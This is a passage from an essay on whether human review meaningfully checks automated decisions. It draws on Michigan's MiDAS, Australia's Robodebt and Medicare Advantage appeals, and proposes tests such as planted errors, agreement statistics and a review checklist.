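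For many automated decisions, the UK and Quebec have chosen roughly this model of review after the decision. It corrects a wrong decision only if the person affected learns of the error, objects and wins.

### What a working right to contest needs

American proposals for regulating AI mostly address whole systems, for example by requiring audits. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for adding an individual right to challenge a decision, modelled on due process. They place such rights on two scales, one from specific rules to broad standards, and the other from rights that guarantee only a procedure to rights that also define the outcome a person is entitled to.

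American credit card law has specific rules for disputing a bill. A customer who finds a billing error has 60 days to report it in writing, and the card company has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute. Meanwhile, the company may not try to collect the disputed amount. The law also defines a billing error, so both sides know what they are arguing about. Article 22 of the GDPR is much vaguer. It lets people "contest the decision" but sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't define what would make the decision wrong.

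For Mrs Pryor, a right to contest would have to start with notice that the office has made a decision about her and that software produced it. She needs the reasons, including the entry about her daughter, and a chance to add facts, such as her bad mornings, even if the form has no box for them. The reviewer must be free to depart from the table's result, because rerunning the table would leave those mornings out again. He should have to answer by a fixed date, and she needs enough help to manage until then.

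A weakness at any point can defeat the whole right. If each of these six things worked for 90 per cent of people, independently of the others, all six would work for only 53 per cent. What works also depends on the person. *Challenging the Machine*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, says that the opportunity to challenge a decision should suit the capacities and circumstances of the people using it. For example, a web form with a 28-day limit may suit a 40-year-old but be useless to someone much older.

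### Why a high reversal rate proves little

In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests to approve treatment in advance, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by KFF, an American health research organisation. The insurers reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that patients or their doctors appealed. The reversal rate ranged from 40 per cent at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90 per cent at Centene.

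This looks like an effective safeguard, but the insurers' new public figures don't have to include how many people appealed. The latest data that do include it are for 2024, in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. People appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the ones they appealed, at least in part. That makes about 380,000 reversals, while some 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. (The two reversal rates cover different insurers and requests, so the lower one for 2025 doesn't show that insurers became stricter.)

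Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 200 people. If 10 per cent of them appeal and 90 per cent of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects only 18 of the 200 refusals, or 9 per cent. If reviewers made no mistakes, it would correct 20. If twice as many people appealed, at the same success rate, it would correct 36.

Insurers may reverse many refusals because their reviewers are fair, because their first decisions were careless, or both. KFF adds that some requests may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later, in which case the first refusal was reasonable on the information available. The appeal rules also matter. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to look carefully the first time. Medicaid and the subsidised insurance marketplaces have no such automatic step, and insurers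 reversed only 47 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicaid and 43 per cent in the marketplaces.

The contrast is starker for older people who need a nursing facility after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. Out of every 1,000 refusals, 171 were reversed, nine were upheld and 820 were never appealed. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the appealed refusals made by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary.

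As with Australia's aged care reviews, the reversal rate doesn't show how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong. The only way to find out is to review them, as Michigan once did with tens of thousands of fraud accusations.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In 2010, after the financial crisis, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Around the same time, the state's auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. These pressures led the agency to commission the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

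MiDAS opened to claimants in October 2013. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a 2023 federal appeals court ruling, describes how the system handled suspected fraud. When the software flagged a claim, it sent the person a questionnaire with a multiple-choice question. Certain answers, or no reply, led to a finding of fraud. The person then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency demanded the benefits back with a 400 per cent fine plus interest, so someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000.

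People accused of fraud by Michigan's automated unemployment system could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. But the Michigan League for Public Policy reports that the notices didn't explain the fraud finding, and that some workers learned of it only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state's auditor concluded that poor notice in 2014 had kept people from appealing in time. In a case reproduced by FindLaw, a claimant named Lucente learned of his fraud penalties when he called the agency to ask what he owed. He accepted that he had not been eligible for some of the money but denied fraud, and the agency rejected his appeal as late.

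People who did appeal usually won. The auditor found that only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Government Technology reports that by the summer of 2014, claimants were showing judges records that disproved the allegations and that the agency had already received. That July, one judge blamed MiDAS in writing for a mistaken fraud notice. The agency nevertheless kept making automated findings until August 2015, so successful appeals corrected individual cases while the same fault continued to affect other people.

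Michigan's unemployment agency found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in its first, partial review, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The complete results appeared that August in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, and nobody had appealed another 62,784. When the agency reviewed these unappealed cases, it reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that software alone had decided and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had involved an investigator.

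About 44,000 wrong findings had therefore stood because nobody appealed them, although more than nine in ten appeals against a fraud finding succeeded. In Michigan, at least, unchallenged decisions were wrong nearly as often as challenged ones. The investigators seem to have prevented some errors, although the cases they received may have differed from the rest. More than two in five of the unappealed findings were still wrong when investigators were involved.

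The famous 93 per cent figure refers only to findings of fraud. The agency said that most of the people it cleared had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The distinction mattered a great deal to them because the fine was for fraud. In other cases, an employer had reported a person's wages for a whole quarter, and the agency had wrongly assumed that the person earned them in the same weeks they received benefits.

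The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, but some claimants had already lost their homes or gone bankrupt, according to Carr. A class action that began in 2015 ended with a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. According to State of Michigan (2022), the state's Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, when MiDAS had already been running for 17 months.

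Four other claimants sued two of the agency's supervisors in federal court. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. The appeals court nevertheless ruled that the supervisors were immune. Although appeal rights had done little for most claimants, the court noted that these four had received notices and had been able to appeal before the state took any money, and that no earlier case clearly made such a procedure unlawful.

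### Robodebt

Michigan's mistake with quarterly wages resembles the central fault in Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used it to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. Software took a person's annual pay from tax records, averaged it over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly, and demanded money back if they couldn't.

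Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and truthfully reported no earnings for the other 13 fortnights. His annual pay of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that he had A$1,000 of unreported income in each fortnight he was out of work. Many people on benefits have irregular earnings, so the method was least reliable for the people the department applied it to.

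A department claiming a debt would normally have to show that the person owes it. Economic Justice Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that Robodebt effectively reversed this burden of proof. The department told people to upload payslips and bank statements for debts that could go back to the 2010–11 tax year. For some periods, its letters had no contact number. UTS (2023) points out that the letters also didn't give the basis for the debt, so people couldn't tell whether it was wrong.

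Some people appealed anyway and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a legal scholar who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled against the use of averaging, as did other members. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that the department neither challenged these rulings nor followed them in other cases. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the rulings public. By not appealing, the department could let one person off and keep sending the same letters to everyone else.

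Outside oversight also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The government did not stop relying solely on averages until late 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method broke social security law. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported, or nearly A$2,000 each on average.

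In July 2023, a royal commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. That is convincing if the missing human would have rung the employer to ask when the man worked, but an official instructed to divide by 26 would have produced the same unlawful debt more slowly.

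The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation, along with measures on transparency, review and auditing. The Ombudsman later found that the health department had not followed those measures in aged care. The commission also made recommendations that addressed the failure of appeals more directly. It said that staff should not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows them to, that senior officials should be told about significant tribunal rulings, and that the tribunal should publish first-instance decisions that affect social security law or policy.

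The government accepted every recommendation at least in principle, but those on automation were only that it "consider" a framework and an auditor. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that it would consider both. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural reasons governments build such systems. His own rulings support his argument, since they were correct but changed nothing for the people who hadn't appealed.

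### Who does not appeal

Frailty is only one reason people don't appeal. They may agree with the decision or think the amount too small to be worth the effort. Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a vendor's article, cites a KFF survey in which many people, including some on Medicare, found their coverage confusing and didn't know how to file an appeal. Insurers' appeal rates in 2024 ranged from 1.6 per cent of refusals at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS, so the procedure and the help available probably also affect whether patients appeal.

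Frail older people probably appeal less often than their cases deserve, though how much less is uncertain. Someone recovering from a broken hip may not open the decision letter until the deadline has passed. A person with dementia may not understand that she has lost anything, or may forget that she meant to ring her son about it. Frail older people may also depend on the organisation they would have to complain about. If someone's carer works for the provider that set their hours of care, appealing can feel like accusing the carer.

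Fear of losing what one already has may be the strongest deterrent to asking for a review. Mrs Pryor has five hours a week. If a review can lower her hours as well as raise them, she may decide not to ask for one, and the reports of Australians whose funding fell after reassessment would give her reason to worry. An office can remove this fear by promising that a review she asks for will never reduce her hours.

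An average appeal rate can hide these differences. Suppose that half of the 200 people wrongly refused have a relative who handles their letters. If 18 per cent of this group and 2 per cent of the others appeal, the overall rate is 10 per cent. The agency then corrects about 16 refusals in this group and two among the others, if nine in ten appeals succeed.

People in the second group may also receive more refusals. The US inspector general found that insurers refused nursing facility care to 40 per cent of the nursing home residents whose providers requested it, compared with 11 per cent of other patients. The difference doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, since residents already receive some care where they live. But if residents are less able to appeal, reviews will miss errors where refusals are most common.

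The Robodebt commission recommended that the agency record on a person's file anything likely to affect their ability to respond, and stop letting these warnings expire automatically. It also recommended more face-to-face help and more social workers. These measures would make it easier to object, but the affected person would still have to start the process. Letting an assessor, doctor or carer start a review would help those who can't, provided that the helper doesn't lose money or favour by doing so.

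### When a later review is enough

Suppose the office's software refuses Mrs Pryor a free bus pass because it has the wrong date of birth. She knows her age, so she will notice the mistake at once. She can pay for a few journeys in the meantime, and the office can refund the fares. Human review on request is enough here, and an officer who checked every bus pass application would waste time he could spend on home care.

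Her five hours of care are different in every respect. She may not realise that anything is wrong, and while she waits, she goes without washing on her bad mornings. If she falls in the shower, the office can't undo the fall by granting the extra hours later. The same is true of a patient whose insurer won't cover a stay in a nursing facility. Medicare pays about $16,000 on average for such a stay, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage insurers deny prior authorization requests for post-acute care*. Few people can pay that much while they appeal. The family of Lokken, a patient in the lawsuit over nH Predict, paid for his care until he died.

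A remedy that would otherwise come too late can be acceptable if the person is supported during the review. A wrong demand for a debt does much less damage if the agency may not collect until it has answered the objection, as in American credit card disputes. An office could likewise keep someone's existing hours in place while it reviews a cut. This costs money when the cut was right, and some people would appeal just to delay the cut. Reclaiming the cost from everyone who loses would also discourage honest appeals, so the office would do better to accept the expense and decide quickly.

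That doesn't help a new applicant like Mrs Pryor, who has no earlier hours to keep. The office could give her ten hours provisionally, but only if she objects, and she is unlikely to object to an error she can't see. Someone therefore needs to consider her case before the decision takes effect.

American constitutional law makes a similar distinction for benefits that people already receive. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stops someone's welfare payments, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting for one. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. Under *Mathews*, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and what the hearing would cost the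 government. The Court thought disability benefits were less urgent because they didn't depend on financial need, and it expected medical reports to make mistakes less likely. A cut to home care is closer to *Goldberg*, because someone who needs help getting out of bed can't wait months for a hearing.

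## How to test and design human review

When a wrong decision can hurt someone before she can appeal, a person has to review the case first, and the agency needs to know whether that reviewer would notice a mistake. Ben Green found that governments mostly assume reviewers will. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 laws, bills and policy documents on human oversight of public algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. None requires an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to test whether its staff can oversee it.

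### Green's two objections

Green first objects that people can't do what these policies ask of them. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. He draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the machine.

Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of the algorithm it used to sort jobseekers, but called it only a "second opinion" when people criticised it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied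 the system bore more of the responsibility than the officers.

The first objection is too strong as a general claim. Green acknowledges that child protection staff in Allegheny County noticed wrong scores, and the later trial in Dane County was fairly favourable to the judge. But his proposal depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works without evidence. The second objection doesn't depend on the first. Even perfect reviewers would not justify a system that should not exist, and they would make it harder to argue against.

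### What an agency would have to prove

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. An algorithm could decide more or less alone if it has passed rigorous tests and the decision needs little discretion. People would decide alone if the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In cases between these two, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

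The agency would then test the people and the software together. Developers would first run cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public to find out where the collaboration fails, then repeat them with the professionals who will use the tool. After the launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. It would also need public approval before the launch. Green's model for this approval is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

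Such tests are expensive. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that they require expertise in psychology or a related field, that results from one setting may not hold in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them. Some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. A checklist is cheaper, with items such as whether someone has told the reviewer about automation bias, but an office could tick every item even if its reviewers caught no errors. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a test where the checklist leaves doubt.

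Cost is a good reason not to test the software that issues bus passes, but it is a weaker reason in home care, where many offices may use the same points table and could share the cost of one test.

One drawback of Green's default is that it favours decisions by people alone, which usually nobody has tested either. If officers would get 150 cases in 1,000 wrong alone and 95 wrong with the table, the agency makes 55 more mistakes for every 1,000 decisions it takes while waiting for approval. The agency should therefore compare the new arrangement with what it does now. The same burden should apply to an agency that wants to remove a person from its decisions, as Australia's health department did in aged care without measuring how often its algorithm was wrong.

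Public approval can't replace the test. Few voters receive home care, so a council might readily approve a tool that works badly for those who do.

### Standards for testing

The EDPS called in its 2025 paper for standard ways to measure how well human oversight works. Europe's standards bodies have started on this. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard, has one section on making people aware of automation bias and another on testing for it. DIN published the draft in August and took comments until 7 October. An international standard with guidance on human oversight is also being prepared, and DIN invited comments on a draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), until February 2026.

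The section on testing matters because the AI Act requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find that this duty is hard to enforce in court and falls mainly on the companies that provide AI systems. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft standard is also meant primarily for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. But a supplier can't know whether a care office gives its officers two or seven minutes per file, so the office will have to do some of the testing itself.

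### Measures that mislead

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it doesn't show whether reviewers change the right results. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. That could mean that the system is good or that the police follow it without thinking. Suppose the points table is wrong for five applicants in 100. One officer changes exactly those five results, and another changes five that were right. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent, but the first officer leaves nobody with the wrong hours, while the second leaves ten people with the wrong hours.

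Setting a target for overrides would make things worse, because an officer could meet it by changing results at random. A very high rate isn't reassuring either, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. The override rate is most useful for comparisons. If one officer's rate drops to zero in March, or if officers raise hours for men more often than for women with similar needs, a manager should find out why.

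Time per case can show that a review was too short, but not that it was good. An average can also hide very short reviews. For example, an officer who spends one minute on each of 54 files and 61 minutes on each of six others averages seven minutes per file. He may have chosen the right six for longer review, but the average would be the same if he hadn't.

When two officers judge the same files separately, their rate of agreement measures consistency, but it can be high by chance. If each approves a random 95 per cent of results without reading anything, they will agree on about 90.5 per cent of files (0.95² + 0.05²). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the officers actually agree on 92 per cent, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement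 could mean that both officers make the same mistakes. Disagreement is more informative because it sets a minimum error rate. If there is a right answer and the officers disagree on 20 per cent of files, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10 per cent.

Reversals on appeal reveal mistakes only in cases that people appeal, and Michigan's unappealed fraud findings show how many mistakes can remain. Reversals may be most useful as test cases, because each one identifies an error that the reviewer missed.

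### Planted errors

A more direct test is to put results that are known to be wrong into the officers' ordinary queue and count how many they correct. Airport software similarly adds pictures of fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they found them. The EDPS recommends inserting deliberate errors partly because people stop paying attention when real errors are rare.

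Suppose the care office plants 60 errors and its officers correct 30. The catch rate is 50 per cent, but 60 cases are only a sample. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval is

0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 60) = 0.5 ± 0.127

or about 37 to 63 per cent. The interval includes 45 per cent, the break-even catch rate when the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and officers spoil 5 per cent of its right results. An office with those error rates still wouldn't know whether its review helps. It would need about 385 planted errors to get within five points either way. The calculation also treats the 60 cases as independent. If the officers differ greatly in skill, the real uncertainty is larger.

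The test must include correct results too, because an officer who changed every result would catch every planted error. The planted errors must also match the mix of obvious and subtle errors the software makes. Suppose 50 of the 60 planted errors are obvious, such as an applicant aged 820, and ten are subtle, such as an answer about bathing that ignores bad mornings. Officers who catch 45 of the obvious errors and two of the subtle ones score 78 per cent. If four in five of the software's real errors are subtle, the same officers would catch only 34 per cent of the real errors.

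The office can't tell from a low score what to fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, explains that detecting errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. The office should sort the 30 misses by cause. If the file contained no sign of the error, the officer needs better information. If he noticed the error but didn't change the result, he may lack authority or fear his manager.

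People who know they are being tested may also be more careful than usual. When the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), which analyses evidence for criminal cases, began hiding test samples among its real ones, its quality director Lori Wilson said that "when you're being tested you're likely to be hypersensitive". Tests can be disguised successfully. From 2015 to 2018, the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples to its analysts, who finished 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

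In the blind firearms tests the laboratory reported between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners made no outright errors, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40 per cent of the comparisons that had a definite answer. An officer could likewise avoid mistakes by referring every difficult file to a senior panel, so the office should count referrals separately from corrections.

### Testing without harming applicants

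If an office plants an error in a real person's file and the officer misses it, the error can hurt that person. Mrs Pryor, for example, would get a letter with the wrong hours. For this reason, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, would confine the "forced error" mode it recommends for high-risk systems to test environments. In its example, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice and correct it. The EDPS would allow regular planted anomalies as long as they don't harm the people affected or the operators' performance.

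Testing officers with invented applicants avoids most of the risk, as invented weapons do in tests of airport screeners. The software must stop the invented applicants' letters from going out and keep them off the waiting list. Reviewing 60 invented files at seven minutes each still takes a full seven-hour day that officers could have spent on real applicants. Officers also can't phone an invented applicant, so the test will underrate those who usually phone, unless a colleague answers as the applicant.

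Staff also deserve some protection. An office can tell them that it runs tests without saying when. It should use the test results mainly to improve the process, since officers who expect punishment for a miss may change automated results just to be safe. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information. This could show whether an officer gives way under pressure, but it is safe only if the cases are invented.

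An office that tests its own reviewers by planting errors has a reason to make those errors easy to catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends regular external audits. It also describes "institutionalised distrust", a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that assumes overseers may be biased or mistaken. Among other things, Laux would rotate people in supervisory roles, let courts hear challenges and require organisations to publish how their oversight performed in tests.

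### Judging first, and having to think

Before seeing the software's figure, the officer could decide how many hours Mrs Pryor needs. The EDPS reports that some radiologists already work this way with AI and that it can reduce automation bias. Answering first also leaves a record, so if he writes "ten", sees "five" and changes his answer, an auditor can ask why. But it doesn't prevent deference, since the dermatology physicians also answered first and still abandoned some correct answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests showing a range instead of a single figure. A range such as "five to ten hours" would at least make the officer choose a number.

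Asking for a judgement first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes someone think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested several. People accepted fewer wrong AI recommendations with these features than with explanations alone. However, they disliked the designs that helped most, and the features mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. An office might therefore accept fewer wrong recommendations on average, with little change among the officers who most need help.

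Later work has extended cognitive forcing functions beyond decisions with a right answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies them to writing with AI, and warns that too much disruption can add mental effort and make people perform worse. Reviewers who face 60 compulsory prompts a day would probably click through them without thinking, so an office should save the prompts for cases where a mistake would matter most.

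### A second reader, or fewer cases

Two officers may catch more errors than one if they judge separately. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second officer reviews the first one's decision, from a parallel check, in which neither knows what the other thinks. A sequential check allows more reflection, but a parallel check prevents the first opinion from influencing the second. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) adopted blind checks in its firearms section, so the second analyst doesn't know what the first found.

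The office must also decide what happens when the officers disagree. The table compares the possible rules, assuming that the software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and that each officer independently corrects half of its errors and wrongly changes 5 per cent of its correct results. The last row also assumes that the office sends an officer only the 200 least certain cases, and that these contain 60 of the 100 errors.

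| Who can change the result | Files read | Errors left uncorrected | Right results spoiled | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One officer | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Either of two officers | 2,000 | 25 | 88 | 113 |
| Two officers, only if both agree | 2,000 | 75 | 2 | 77 |
| One officer, uncertain cases only | 200 | 70 | 7 | 77 |

If either officer can change a result alone, adding the second does more harm than good by this measure. But if the software's errors all give people too little care and the officers' errors all give too much, letting either officer act alone is better than requiring both to agree, as long as too little care is more than about 1.7 times as bad as too much. Working in pairs would help less if the officers tend to miss the same errors. The EDPS wants a documented tie-breaker for disagreements.

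Sending officers only the uncertain cases does as well as the best two-officer rule with a tenth of the reading, and officers could use the time saved to review those cases more carefully. But 40 errors are in files nobody opens. A points table also doesn't measure how uncertain its scores are. A rule that selects scores near a boundary would send Mrs Pryor's case, with 15 points, to an officer, but it would miss someone with the same problem and 12 points.

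### Random reassessment and written reasons

The office has to check some ordinary cases at random to find errors that the software doesn't flag and applicants don't challenge. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10 per cent of decision logs. Logs don't show what nobody wrote down, so an assessor who doesn't know the first score should visit at least some of the sampled applicants and fully reassess them. If 40 of 400 reassessments show that the first result was wrong, the error rate is about 10 per cent, with an interval of roughly 7 to 13 per cent. This estimate includes kinds of mistakes that nobody had anticipated, which tests with planted errors miss.

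Auditing a sample of decisions does little for people outside the sample, and it usually happens after the decisions have taken effect. The EDPS therefore recommends checking more of the high-risk and low-confidence cases, including a range of different people, and using the findings to correct the system. A random sample is still needed to estimate the overall error rate.

Requiring written reasons takes less work. Many offices ask for them only when an officer disagrees with the software, which makes agreeing quicker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends also documenting reasons for agreement and auditing a sample of agreements. This narrows the difference in effort, but there is little direct evidence that it improves decisions. An officer can paste "consistent with the assessment" into every case, or have a language model vary the wording. A better form would ask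 which fact the officer checked and how, as in "rang the applicant, who lives alone". An auditor could then verify some of these checks by ringing the same applicants.

### A checklist

An agency can use the questions below before it introduces a system and whenever the software changes. A court can't run a planted-error test, but it can ask whether the agency ran one, and be sceptical if the agency had years to collect evidence and has none. The questions follow the four conditions for meaningful involvement, all of which a review has to meet.

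| Condition | Question | Evidence to ask for | What counts against the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Can the reviewer replace the result before it takes effect? | Written authority, and past overrides that stood | He can only refer the case or rerun the software |
| Power | Can he report a fault that affects many people? | Reports from staff and the changes that followed | The office corrects single cases and leaves the fault in place |
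| Information | Could he detect the error from what he sees? | Planted errors, with the misses sorted by cause | The missing fact appears nowhere in his file |
| Information | Does he know where the software tends to fail? | Error rates from random reassessments, and training on real failures | He has received only a general warning |
| Independent judgement | Does he correct wrong results and leave right ones alone? | Catch rate and false override rate, with intervals | The catch rate is below the break-even point, or nobody has measured it |
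| Independent judgement | Is it as easy and safe to disagree as to agree? | Rules on written reasons, pay and appraisal | Only overrides need a reason or lead to an investigation |
| Time | How long did he spend on each person? | The full range of times, as well as the average | Many files were open for only a few seconds |
| Time | Could he finish his work if he corrected every error he found? | Daily caseload, and the time an override takes | The quota can be met only by approving most results unread |
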